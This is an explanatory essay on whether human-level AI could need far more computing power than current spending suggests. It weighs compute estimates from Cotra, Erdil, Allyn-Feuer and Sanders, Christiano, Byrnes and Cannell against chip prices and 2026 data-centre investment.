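# Could human-level AI need far more computing power than current spending suggests?

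## What is being asked, and how compute and its cost are measured

Human-level artificial intelligence, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is software that could do the range of mental work people do. Nobody has yet built a system that everyone accepts as an example. Developers make today's strongest systems by machine learning, in which computers tune a formula's billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, on text, images and practice tasks until the results are good. More computation has generally produced better systems, and computation is easy to count and price, so forecasters often start by estimating how much a human-level system would take, then estimate when somebody will be able to pay for it.

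The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, Cotra made six estimates of the computing power required, by analogy with brains and evolution. She assigned a 10% probability to all six being far too low. If something like that is true, human-level AI could cost much more than anyone now plans to spend. The opposing view is that the data centres already built or under construction are enough, or nearly enough.

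### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measure the total amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measure the speed of a chip or data centre. The Nvidia H100, which analysts use as the standard for comparing chips, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the number format common in training. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

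Training compute is the computation a developer uses once to produce a model. Inference compute is what the developer uses to run the model each time somebody queries it, so the total keeps growing for as long as the model is in use.

Training has stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text and other data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts it according to how well it did.

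Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some base year, just as a car's range is its fuel multiplied by the distance it travels per litre.

### Three things people mean by "human-level"

In the loosest sense, human-level AI is a system that can do the work at any price. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) presents this alongside Microsoft's description of an AI that matches human performance at all tasks, and notes that the field has no single unambiguous definition.

 

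Neither formula mentions price. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to settle claims about AGI, nonetheless lists OpenAI's charter among definitions that require AI to do the work "more cheaply" than people. The charter does not state that condition, and the difference shows how easily price can be added to or left out of the discussion. The paper also points out that a system can displace a worker through cost and scale without matching human cognition.

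A stricter definition of human-level AI also limits its cost. In a forecasting contest, the funder Open Philanthropy asked about AI that could do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, took human cost to be $25 an hour and clearly distinguished this standard from what they called expensive superhuman AGI. They also required cheap, capable robots, since much valuable work is physical.

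The remaining meaning is AI that can replace nearly all the work people do remotely, which removes the need for robots but adds a requirement of scale. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* notes that people could do nearly 40% of US jobs entirely remotely, and that these jobs account for a larger share of national income than of employment.

The compute requirement is different in each case. Suppose that a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP (derived below). Then $25 buys 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, enough to run a system for an hour at about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A system that needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s costs about $360 an hour, so it could count as human-level if price is ignored but would be far too expensive if it has to match human cost. How likely such a system is depends partly on how much computation the brain performs. Estimates range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, cited by Epoch AI, to 10²⁰ or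 10²¹ FLOP/s, from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders.

Replacing remote work requires a large stock of chips as well as a low hourly price. If one H100 could do as much work per hour as one person, which is a generous assumption, the largest known data centre could cover the hours of about six million full-time workers. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts that data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and chips can run all week while people work about forty hours. Forty per cent of American jobs is more than sixty million, so replacing them would take about ten such data centres, or about a hundred if each job needed ten chips.

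These gaps can close quickly once a system exists. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year, although much of the improvement in top performance came from models that cost more to run. At that rate, the price of the $360 system would fall to $25 in one to two years. Doing a job is harder than passing a benchmark, so the real lag could be longer.

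### From operations to dollars

Cotra's method, with the timing taken out, comes down to one line of arithmetic:

> dollars needed = compute requirement with base-year algorithms ÷ (algorithmic gain since the base year × FLOP per dollar)

Epoch AI later built an interactive forecasting model that does the same calculation starting from investment. It multiplies investment by hardware price-performance to get physical FLOP, adjusts for better algorithms to get effective FLOP, and compares the result with the compute requirement.

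Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, calculate FLOP per dollar by multiplying a chip's peak speed by its utilisation (the share of that peak it reaches in practice) and by the 3,600 seconds in an hour, then dividing by the hourly rent. They assume utilisation of 15–35% in pre-training. At 35%, an H100 performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. Its rent rose from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 to near $3 by August, according to figures from the data firm Silicon Data in the Russian news item *Какая амортизация GPU?* ("What GPU depreciation?", 2026). At $3, a dollar buys about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

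A finished training run gives a better rate. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It got the same cost whether it used rental prices or depreciation plus electricity. Epoch AI puts the run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest it knows of, which works out to about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. The true rate may be lower, because these figures imply utilisation of about 57%, well above what Denain and Wu assume, and Epoch AI warns that they rest on vague public statements.

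| Basis for the price | FLOP per dollar | Run of 10²⁷ FLOP | Run of 10³⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, Epoch AI's estimates | 1 × 10¹⁸ | $1 billion | $1 trillion |
| H100 at $3 an hour, 35% utilisation | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | $2.4 billion | $2.4 trillion |
| H100 at $3 an hour, 15% utilisation | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | $5.6 billion | $5.6 trillion |

Newer chips raise the figure again. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 offers about 2.3 times the H100's peak performance per dollar of purchase price, which would bring the second row close to 10¹⁸ if rents followed purchase prices. It is unclear whether they do. Silicon Data had the rent of a B200, another recent Nvidia chip, rising from just under $5 an hour to between $5.50 and $5.80 by August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports, citing Ornn Data, that the rent has more than doubled since January. A round 10¹⁸ is a fair working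 figure for late 2026, towards the cheap end of the price range.

A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's, would therefore cost about $1 billion, and one of 10³⁰ FLOP about $1 trillion. At 35% utilisation, the largest known data centre would finish the smaller run in about three weeks and the larger in about sixty years. Cotra assumed that no project would spend more than 1% of the largest economy's yearly output on a training run. For the United States, that limit is now roughly $300 billion, which the larger run would exceed.

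Both prices assume that the requirement is stated for today's algorithms. If it is stated for older ones, it has to be divided by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since then, which is much more uncertain than anything in the table. Suppose a run would need 10³⁰ FLOP with the algorithms of three years ago. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since then, the gain is 27 and the run costs about $37 billion. If they have improved tenfold a year, the gain is 1,000 and the run costs $1 billion. Published estimates cover both rates. An Epoch AI essay on the subject gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and calls the evidence shoddy.

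The gain may vary with scale, in which case no single number describes it. The essay describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. A gain that grows this way cannot be separated cleanly from the effect of scale. Much of the measured gain may also come from better training data, including data generated by larger models, and the usual accounts leave out the compute used to produce those larger models.

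The sum covers one successful run and leaves out the failed runs and the experiments developers use to decide what to run. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. At those ratios, a developer whose final run cost $1 billion would spend roughly $4 billion to $10 billion on research and development compute in total.

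The cost of buying hardware is separate from the price of a single run on it. An Epoch AI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 chips. At Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 per H100, those chips alone would cost over $5 billion, though the owner could use them for other work for years afterwards. Comparing the price of one run with the industry's total capital expenditure therefore confuses the cost of using hardware with the cost of buying it.

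### Where a larger bill could hide

There are four places where the cost of human-level AI could turn out much higher than a forecaster expects.

1. The system may have to be larger than thought. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data, and the most efficient use of compute increases both at about the same rate. A model with ten times the parameters therefore takes about a hundred times the training compute, and each use of it costs about ten times as much.

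2. Training may take more experience than thought. Cotra's report has a quantity for this, the effective horizon length: roughly, how much data it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. For a question about one sentence, the sentence may be enough. For running a company it could be years of events. In three of her estimates she varied only this length, and the centre of the range moved from about 10³² FLOP to about 10³⁷, with 2020 algorithms. She considered it the largest source of uncertainty in the whole forecast.

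3. Returns to compute may flatten. If each tenfold increase buys less improvement than the one before, a forecaster who extends the trend of smaller models in a straight line will set the requirement too low, even with the right figures for every model built so far.

4. Running the system may be expensive. This cost falls outside the sum above, which covers training only, and it matters most to anyone who means AI at human cost or AI that replaces remote work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 16% chance that the running cost of a human-equivalent system would fall below $25 an hour by 2043, even supposing that researchers had by then found the algorithms and a way to train them quickly. It was the lowest probability they gave to any step in their forecast.

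## The case that human-level AI needs far more compute than assumed

The case has four premises. Nobody has measured how much computation a human-level system needs. The tasks that AI has taken over so far may be the ones that need the least computation. The remaining tasks may need much more. And a system uses computation every hour it runs, so its owner has to keep paying for it.

The first premise, that nobody knows how much computing power human-level AI requires, is hard to dispute. Researchers have no human-level system to measure and no theory of how much computation a given ability takes. They argue by analogy instead, mostly with the brain, and their estimates of the brain's own computation differ by a factor of up to a hundred million. This uncertainty alone doesn't support the pessimistic case, because the requirement could as easily be lower than forecasters assume as higher.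 The other premises have to show that forecasters' assumptions are probably too low.

### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play draughts or take reasoning tests at an adult standard, but nobody could give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Moravec argued that natural selection had worked on seeing, grasping and walking for hundreds of millions of years, so brains do these things very efficiently and people find them effortless. Arithmetic and chess are recent, and brains do them slowly and badly. It is therefore easier to build a machine that matches people at arithmetic than one that matches them at walking.

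Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, argues in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that machines first take over the tasks brains do poorly, and need very little computation for them. Brains are better at each later task, so machines have a smaller advantage when they first succeed at it. By his rough figures, computers may be billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the work of Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. If the pattern continues, the last tasks to be automated will take at least as much computation as a brain uses on them.

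Erdil also points out that reasoning models and agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps) generate a lot of intermediate text for every line of answer or every action, which makes them slower and more expensive to run than earlier chatbots. He expects this trend to continue as people ask for longer tasks that involve images and more background material.

Three data points are weak evidence for a trend, and these measure speed, while the argument is about cost. They also compare technologies of very different ages. Engineers had been improving electronic arithmetic for about eighty years when Erdil wrote, whereas Deep Research was less than three months old. Some of the shrinkage may be due to the product being new rather than to the task. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a tenfold cost advantage grows to a thousandfold in two or three years.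 Moravec's paradox is a reasonable guide to what AI will cost when it first manages a task, which is all Erdil claims, but it gives much less reason to expect the cost to stay high.

### How many abilities are missing

The third premise depends on a rough estimate of how much is left to automate. Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the automation company Mechanize with Erdil, gave one in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *AGI is still 30 years away*. He said training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, and that AI had gained perhaps three big abilities in that time: playing complex games, using language, and the abstract reasoning needed for mathematics and coding. That is about one ability for every three orders of magnitude.

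Besiroglu also listed three abilities that AI might still lack: staying coherent over very long tasks, acting autonomously, and understanding images, sound and video as fully as a person does. At the earlier rate, gaining them would take another nine orders of magnitude of compute. He thought the world could manage three or four before data centres, power supply and chip factories took up a sizeable share of economic output.

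In money, the difference is enormous. Three or four orders of magnitude above the Grok 4 run would cost $500 billion to $5 trillion at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Nine would cost $500 quadrillion, which is thousands of times the world's yearly output. Better chips and algorithms would bring both figures down, but they would have to bring the second one down a very long way. (Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and compute, has a related worry, which starts from how slowly prediction error falls as training grows.)

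The weak point of this argument is how it counts abilities. Someone who expected autonomy and long-term coherence to arrive together would get six orders of magnitude instead of nine, and someone who counted language and reasoning as one past ability would get thirteen or fourteen. Patel also questioned why using a computer for days at a time should require a thousand times more compute, when turning a language model into a competent chatbot took about 1% extra and reasoning seemed to take a similarly small share.

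Besiroglu answered that reasoning seems to take little compute only because years of work had already produced the underlying models. In 2015 it would have required training on tens of thousands of chips, with trillions of words of data that nobody had assembled. He is right about 2015, but those models now exist, so the forecast depends on how much more compute the next ability needs. Erdil gave Patel a better answer, which was that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, had also looked like a foundation for general intelligence, but its approach worked poorly when researchers tried to extend it to mathematics. Today's language models might similarly fail to extend to autonomous work.

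Erdil also thinks that people underestimate how much jobs involve. He expected AI to be able to book a flight by the end of 2025, but did not expect this to replace travel agents, because booking flights takes up little of their time. He thinks most of the job is combining such tasks, and a system that can do each task separately may still need much more training before it can do the whole job.

### The price of an hour's work

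Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quantified the fourth premise. They started from the brain to assess whether a machine could meet their threshold of human cost, $25 an hour.

A neuron passes signals to other neurons across junctions called synapses. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assigned about a million FLOP to each synaptic event, meaning each time a signal crosses a synapse. They drew on research that measured how large an artificial network has to be before it reproduces the behaviour of one real neuron fairly precisely. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each passes on about one signal a second, the multiplication gives their total for the whole brain:

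> 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second × 10⁶ FLOP per event = 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith counted the same signals but assigned each far fewer operations, which gave a far lower estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

An hour at this speed takes 3.6 × 10²³ to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the late-2026 price of 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, that comes to $360,000 to $3.6 million, so costs would have to fall by a factor of 14,000 to 144,000 to reach $25. According to the paper, hardware and software together must provide a similar gain of at least five orders of magnitude.

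Cheaper chips would close part of the gap. Erdil projects that if present trends continue, a dollar will buy 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in about twenty years, 300 times the late-2026 figure. An hour of brain-scale computation would then cost $1,200 to $12,000. To bring that down to $25, software would have to do the brain's work with 50 to 500 times less computation than the brain supposedly uses. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought this possible. Their estimate for an early human-level system spans nine orders of magnitude, from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, and they arrived at a 16% chance of getting under $25 an hour.

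Their headline forecast, a 0.4% chance of AGI at human cost by 2043, depends less on compute than this might suggest. They reached it by multiplying ten probabilities, each one conditional on the steps before it:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running cost falls below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% |
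| Industry massively expands chip and power production | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation, caution advised by AI itself, war, pandemic or depression (five steps) | 38% |

If the running cost were certain to fall below $25 an hour, the product would rise to only 2.5%. If chip and power production were also certain to expand, it would be about 5%. Someone who quotes the 0.4% as evidence of a huge compute requirement is therefore relying mostly on the paper's estimates for algorithms, learning speed, robots and political upheaval. The 16% is the part that bears on compute, and it depends on the figure of a million operations per synaptic event.

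### Is a synaptic event worth a million operations?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputed that figure in a long series of comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Sanders answered for the authors. If each biological neuron is worth millions of artificial ones, he asked, why are machines already so good at things that use large parts of the brain? On that figure, replicating the human visual cortex should take millions of times more compute than anyone had ever used, yet machines matched people on a range of visual tests. Networks of a few hundred thousand artificial neurons could control robots that grasped and walked, although the paper's figures suggested that such networks should do worse than a nematode worm.

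His sharpest example was the self-driving car. Driving takes perception, prediction, planning and control, all of which brains do well, so Christiano supposed that it uses a tenth of the brain. By the paper's figures, a tenth of a brain is at least 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. He put existing self-driving cars at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 100,000 times less, so anyone who believed the paper should have been amazed that the cars worked at all.

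Sanders called this an excellent argument and said the paper's estimate should perhaps change, though he was reluctant to accept that. He said the cars learned far more slowly than people and coped badly with crowded parking lots, unfamiliar signs, heavy snow, or a firefighter waving traffic around a burning car. He suggested that brittle driving might take 0.1% of a brain and robust driving 10%, but said he did not know. He also applied the paper's method to driving as if forecasting in 2010. Starting from 1% of a brain and widening the range as the paper does, he got 10¹⁴ to 10²³ FLOP/s. That range would have included 10¹⁴ and been consistent with the first decade or more of failures.

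A forecast that spans nine orders of magnitude is likely to include the answer, so this defence gives it little support. When the answer turns up at the very bottom of the range, the middle was probably too high. Pessimists can also reply that people only see the tasks machines have managed, which will naturally be the ones that need the least computation. That reply fits driving poorly, because driving depends on vision and movement, where Moravec's paradox says that brains are most efficient and machines should need the most computation to keep up. If the whole brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, as Erdil assumes, a tenth of it performs 10¹⁴, which is what Christiano thought the cars used. This comparison covers only one skill and relies on a guess at how much of the brain that skill occupies, so it cannot settle how much computation the brain performs, but it fits the lower figure much better.

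Christiano also raised a physical objection. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is known as the Landauer limit. If the brain performed 10²⁰ operations a second and each erased 16 bits, it would use about 5 watts on erasure alone, nearly half of its power by his reckoning. At 10²¹ operations a second, it would use about 50 watts on erasure, more than the whole brain uses. Sanders replied that an operation need not erase 16 bits, and that people make too much of the limit.

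He has a point, because simulating a physical process, such as turbulent water, can take far more operations than the number of bits the process erases. The brain could therefore escape the limit and still take a great deal of computation to simulate. But then the million operations are what it takes to copy a neuron's physical behaviour, and it is unclear why an AI that only has to do the neuron's job would need as many. Christiano made much the same objection, noting that synapses also have to stay alive, grow and repair themselves, and that much of their chemistry may play no part in the computation. He thought something like even odds would be more reasonable than the confidence expressed in the paper, even before counting the successes of machine learning.

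Sanders conceded that the paper might have overstated how much information a neuron's firing carries, and that a smaller artificial network might reproduce a neuron if someone looked for one. Cutting the estimate by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. With the other steps unchanged, that would raise the headline figure from 0.4% to between 0.6% and 0.9%.

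Christiano also objected to multiplying the steps' probabilities together. Better algorithms can make up for fewer chips, and vice versa, so he argued that it makes little sense to require success on both separately. He compared this to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by requiring each number to be above average, which gives 1 in 32 instead of the correct 1 in 2. He later withdrew the comparison for the running-cost step, because the paper does allow at that step for algorithms that beat the brain. Sanders answered that each probability already assumed success on the earlier steps. That accounts for correlations between steps, but leaves open whether every step is necessary.

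### Enough chips for everyone's work

If a brain performs only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, price is no obstacle. That much computation costs $3.60 an hour in late 2026. Erdil uses this low estimate of the brain's computation and still expects the full automation of remote work to take about twenty years, because he thinks there will be too few chips.

His reasoning starts from Moravec's paradox. If machines have lost their advantage by the time the last tasks are automated, and AI still needs more examples than people do to learn something, then automating all remote work will at first take at least as much computation as the brains of the people who now do it. He thinks the natural date for this is when the total computing power of the world's AI systems passes that of the world's brains. Eight billion brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each make 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. All of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024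 came to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, a two-thousandth of that total and equal to the brains of four million people.

He supposes that the world will one day spend $10 trillion a year on data-centre computation, about a hundred times what buyers spent on Nvidia's chips in 2024. At 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar, that buys 3 × 10³³ FLOP a year, or about 10²⁶ every second. This is about twelve times the total for all human brains, a margin he thinks sensible because nobody knows whether AI will use computation more or less efficiently than brains do. The argument would fail if the brain were as powerful as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think, because 10²⁶ FLOP/s would then equal only 100,000 to a million brains.

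The shortfall of a factor of two thousand applies only if AI has to match everyone in the world. Most people do not have remote jobs, and AI does not need to match the brains of children or farmers to replace an accountant. Giving 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to each of the roughly sixty million Americans who could work remotely would take 6 × 10²² FLOP/s, fifteen times the combined computing power of the Nvidia chips in use in late 2024. Because chips can run all week, the requirement falls to about four times that amount, or ten times if the chips reach only a third of their peak speed in practice. An industry that keeps growing quickly can cover a factor of ten in a few years, but a factor of two thousand takes much longer.

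Erdil also uses revenue to reach his estimate of twenty years. He estimates that remote work earns $20 trillion a year worldwide. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years, but growth of this kind usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year through the 1990s, ten times in all, but has doubled at most twice since then after adjusting for inflation. Erdil puts the chance that remote work is fully automated within ten years of his writing at about 30%.

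Erdil doubts that better algorithms will quickly make up for a shortage of chips. The shortage would slow algorithmic progress too, he argues, because researchers need computing power to find new methods, and the most important methods seem to help only at large scale. He calls these arguments "not very strong" and gives about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips hardly grows.

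### What a chip earns

A plausible objection is that AI workers will be much better than human ones. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as it has chips for. It can also model those copies on its best employees, whereas measuring computing power in human brains assumes average ones. The copies may think faster than people, and they do not sleep. A chip with the computing power of one brain might therefore do the work of many people.

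Erdil agrees that this should happen eventually, perhaps after AI has automated most of the economy. For the nearer future, he argues that AI already has these advantages and they have not raised revenue per chip. In April 2025 the world had a few million H100-equivalents, and the AI industry earned a few tens of billions of dollars a year. That is about $10,000 a year for each chip, close to the world's average output per person. The figure had hardly changed since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, although the models had improved greatly. He would not have been surprised to see it fall by 2030.

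Chip rents in 2026 give a rough check on Erdil's expectation of flat or falling returns. An H100 rented for close to $3 an hour in August, according to Silicon Data, or about $26,000 over a full year. That is roughly two and a half times the $10,000 a year that Erdil's average chip earned. It is also up by half from about $17,500 at January's rate, even though the H100 is an ageing model. Both comparisons count against his expectation, but rent is what an AI company pays for a chip, while revenue is what its customers pay for the results. Investors can cover the difference for years, and rents also rise when chips are scarce.

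His broader point holds even at $26,000. He estimates that Americans whose jobs can be done remotely earn a total of $7.4 trillion a year, or about $120,000 each, for a forty-hour week. At the same hourly pay, a chip that did such a job as well as a person and ran around the clock would bring in about $500,000 a year. An H100 rents for a twentieth of that, and in 2025 the average chip brought in a fiftieth. If chips with as much computing power as a brain could already do a good employee's work, companies would be bidding far more for them.

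Revenue is an imperfect measure of what AI workers could do. Competition between AI companies passes much of the benefit on to customers as low prices. Also, a system that can do nine-tenths of a job earns only what a useful tool earns, because a person still has to do the rest. If it learned the last tenth, it could earn the whole wage, so revenue per chip might stay flat for years and then rise very steeply. The low revenue shows that AI in 2025 got far less paid work out of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s than a person does, but not whether closing that gap would take more computation or better software. Forecasters have set the compute requirement too low only if it would take more computation.

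## The case that existing hardware and investment are enough, or close to it

Most people can do a skilled adult job after two or three decades of learning. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, an estimate that comes from counting the signals between neurons, its computation over about 32 years comes to:

> 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train Grok 4 is 500 times the estimate for a human lifetime. Grok 4 dates from 2025, and later models may have used more, but no public estimate exists for the strongest closed models of 2026. At the late-2026 price of 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, a human lifetime of computation costs about $1 million. Because developers have already used far more computation on one model than a person uses in growing up, people who think today's hardware is enough conclude that the models' remaining shortcomings are probably not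 due to a lack of computation.

The comparison can hold even with a fairly large error in the estimate for the brain. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, and training Grok 4 took five times that. At the 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders proposed, a lifetime would take 200 to 2,000 times as much computation as training Grok 4 did, and the argument would fail.

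### A human-level system on a gaming card

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, went further in January 2023. He estimated the hardware needed to run, not train, a human-level system, assuming somebody had discovered how to build it and developers had then spent about three years making it efficient. The system had to do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card of the time, could run such a system at human speed.

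He started from Carlsmith's count of signals crossing synapses but preferred the lower figures, which gave him 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second. He allowed one FLOP per signal because he thought a neuron's part in the brain's algorithm might be as simple as a few logical ANDs and ORs. He then argued that the true requirement was perhaps 100 times lower still, since a programmer who understood how the brain learns would not need to copy it neuron by neuron. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them.

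Byrnes therefore called 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit. The RTX 4090 graphics card performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. He admitted he had no justification for the factor of 100, but without it, his estimate roughly matches the card's speed.

A chip also has to fetch the data it works on. Byrnes estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, which the card could read through 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised this upper estimate to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, but Byrnes did not change his probabilities.

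The main technical objection is that graphics chips reach their top speed only when they multiply large, full tables of numbers. Each neuron connects to a tiny fraction of the others, so a chip running a copy of the brain's layout would waste most of its operations on zeros or spend most of its time waiting for memory. In a reply to Byrnes, an engineer who works on AI chips estimated that such a copy would take up 68 terabytes, assuming 68 billion neurons, 1,000 connections each and one byte per connection. Holding it in memory would take about 960 data-centre chips, which would cost $24 million, or perhaps $50 million with the other equipment.

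Even the higher figure is tiny next to the cost of the largest known data centre. It would matter more if human-level AI also had to match the cost of a human. At $3 an hour per chip, 960 chips cost nearly $2,900 an hour. On the engineer's figures, they could run about twenty copies of the system from the same memory, lowering the cost to about $145 an hour per copy, still well above $25.

Byrnes's estimate assumes that researchers have already found the algorithm. If they miss an important principle that the brain uses, they may have to make up for it with far more computation, and he listed this first among the ways he could be badly wrong.

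### Capability and total training compute

Jacob Cannell, another AI researcher, tried to make the connection between computation and ability more general. In 2022 he proposed that the abilities of the best systems, biological or artificial, depend mainly on how much computation they have spent on learning. He calculated this by multiplying a system's operations per second by the time it spent learning, and he compared 17 animals, brain regions and AI programs. These are some of his figures:

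| System | Computation spent on learning |
|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet, image recognition | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| AlphaGo, plays Go | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| VPT, plays the video game Minecraft | 5 × 10²² |
| GPT-3, language model | 3 × 10²³ |
| Language areas of the human brain | 10²⁴ |
| Whole human brain | 10²⁵ |

His figure for a human is ten times the one at the start of this section, because he assumed ordinary chips would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to do the brain's work. He extended the trend in training compute and expected AI to become about as intelligent as people between 2026 and 2032, and he put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 75%.

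One objection is that a baby does not start from nothing, since evolution spent hundreds of millions of years designing its brain. Cannell replied that a person has to learn most of the information in an adult brain, because the genome can hold only a tiny fraction of it. He also saw no sign of a special human design, since other mammals have the same main brain parts and human ancestors had too little time to evolve new ones. In his view, people have a large primate brain that learns for longer than other primates' brains do, and language lets them learn from earlier generations.

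The argument's weakness is how Cannell measured ability. He thought VPT's intelligence was between a cat's and a raven's, but nobody has a scale to check that against. AlphaGo used less computation than a cat and could beat professional Go players, which makes sense only because it learned nothing except Go. Total compute is a poor guide to what a system can do unless one also knows what it learned from and how.

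Cannell's list includes the computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum from 2018 to 2022. They did work equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is a hundred times the estimate for Grok 4 and, by his measure, 5,000 human lifetimes of computation. So the world already had enough hardware to match a human lifetime many times over, but hardware was clearly not sufficient by itself, because the mining involved no learning.

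His forecast has become easier to test. Grok 4 used about 50 times his figure for a human. He expected compute to stop being the obstacle for projects that exceeded this figure by several orders of magnitude, and a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would exceed it by three. If developers reach that scale and their systems still cannot replace most workers, the systems must lack something other than total compute.

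### What companies are buying

The four largest buyers of data-centre hardware, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta, had over $210 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The nine-month figures below come from a Turkish news item, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) ("They spent a fortune on artificial intelligence! $497 billion invested in 9 months"). They are slightly lower than Fitzgerald's figures, which also include finance leases (long leases that companies treat much like purchases).

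| Period | Capital expenditure of the four companies |
|---|---|
| All of 2024 | about $250 billion |
| January to September 2025 | $257 billion |
| January to September 2026 | $497 billion |
| All of 2026, as planned | $720–740 billion |

None of the four has published a total for 2027. Amazon told investors it expects to spend "meaningfully more" than this year's $220 billion. Alphabet told investors its spending will "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. Bank of America estimates the largest data-centre operators could spend up to $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

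SpaceX also plans to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, with the 2027 money going to its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* ("Tech giants lost $900 billion in value because of AI"), citing the Financial Times. Meta (2026) expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026 and is selling shares to help pay for its plans.

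Not all of this spending goes to AI chips. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter. Alphabet says about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and the rest to data centres, some of which will last for decades.

Nvidia's sales are a better guide to the number of chips. The company reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, up 110% in a year. Some of that came from networking equipment and other processors. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the GB300 provides the computing power of one H100 for about $11,300. If only half of the revenue came from AI chips sold at that price, Nvidia sold the equivalent of nearly five million H100s in one quarter. All of its data-centre chips in use at the end of 2024 were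 equivalent to about four million H100s. Google also makes its own AI chips, so the world total is growing faster still.

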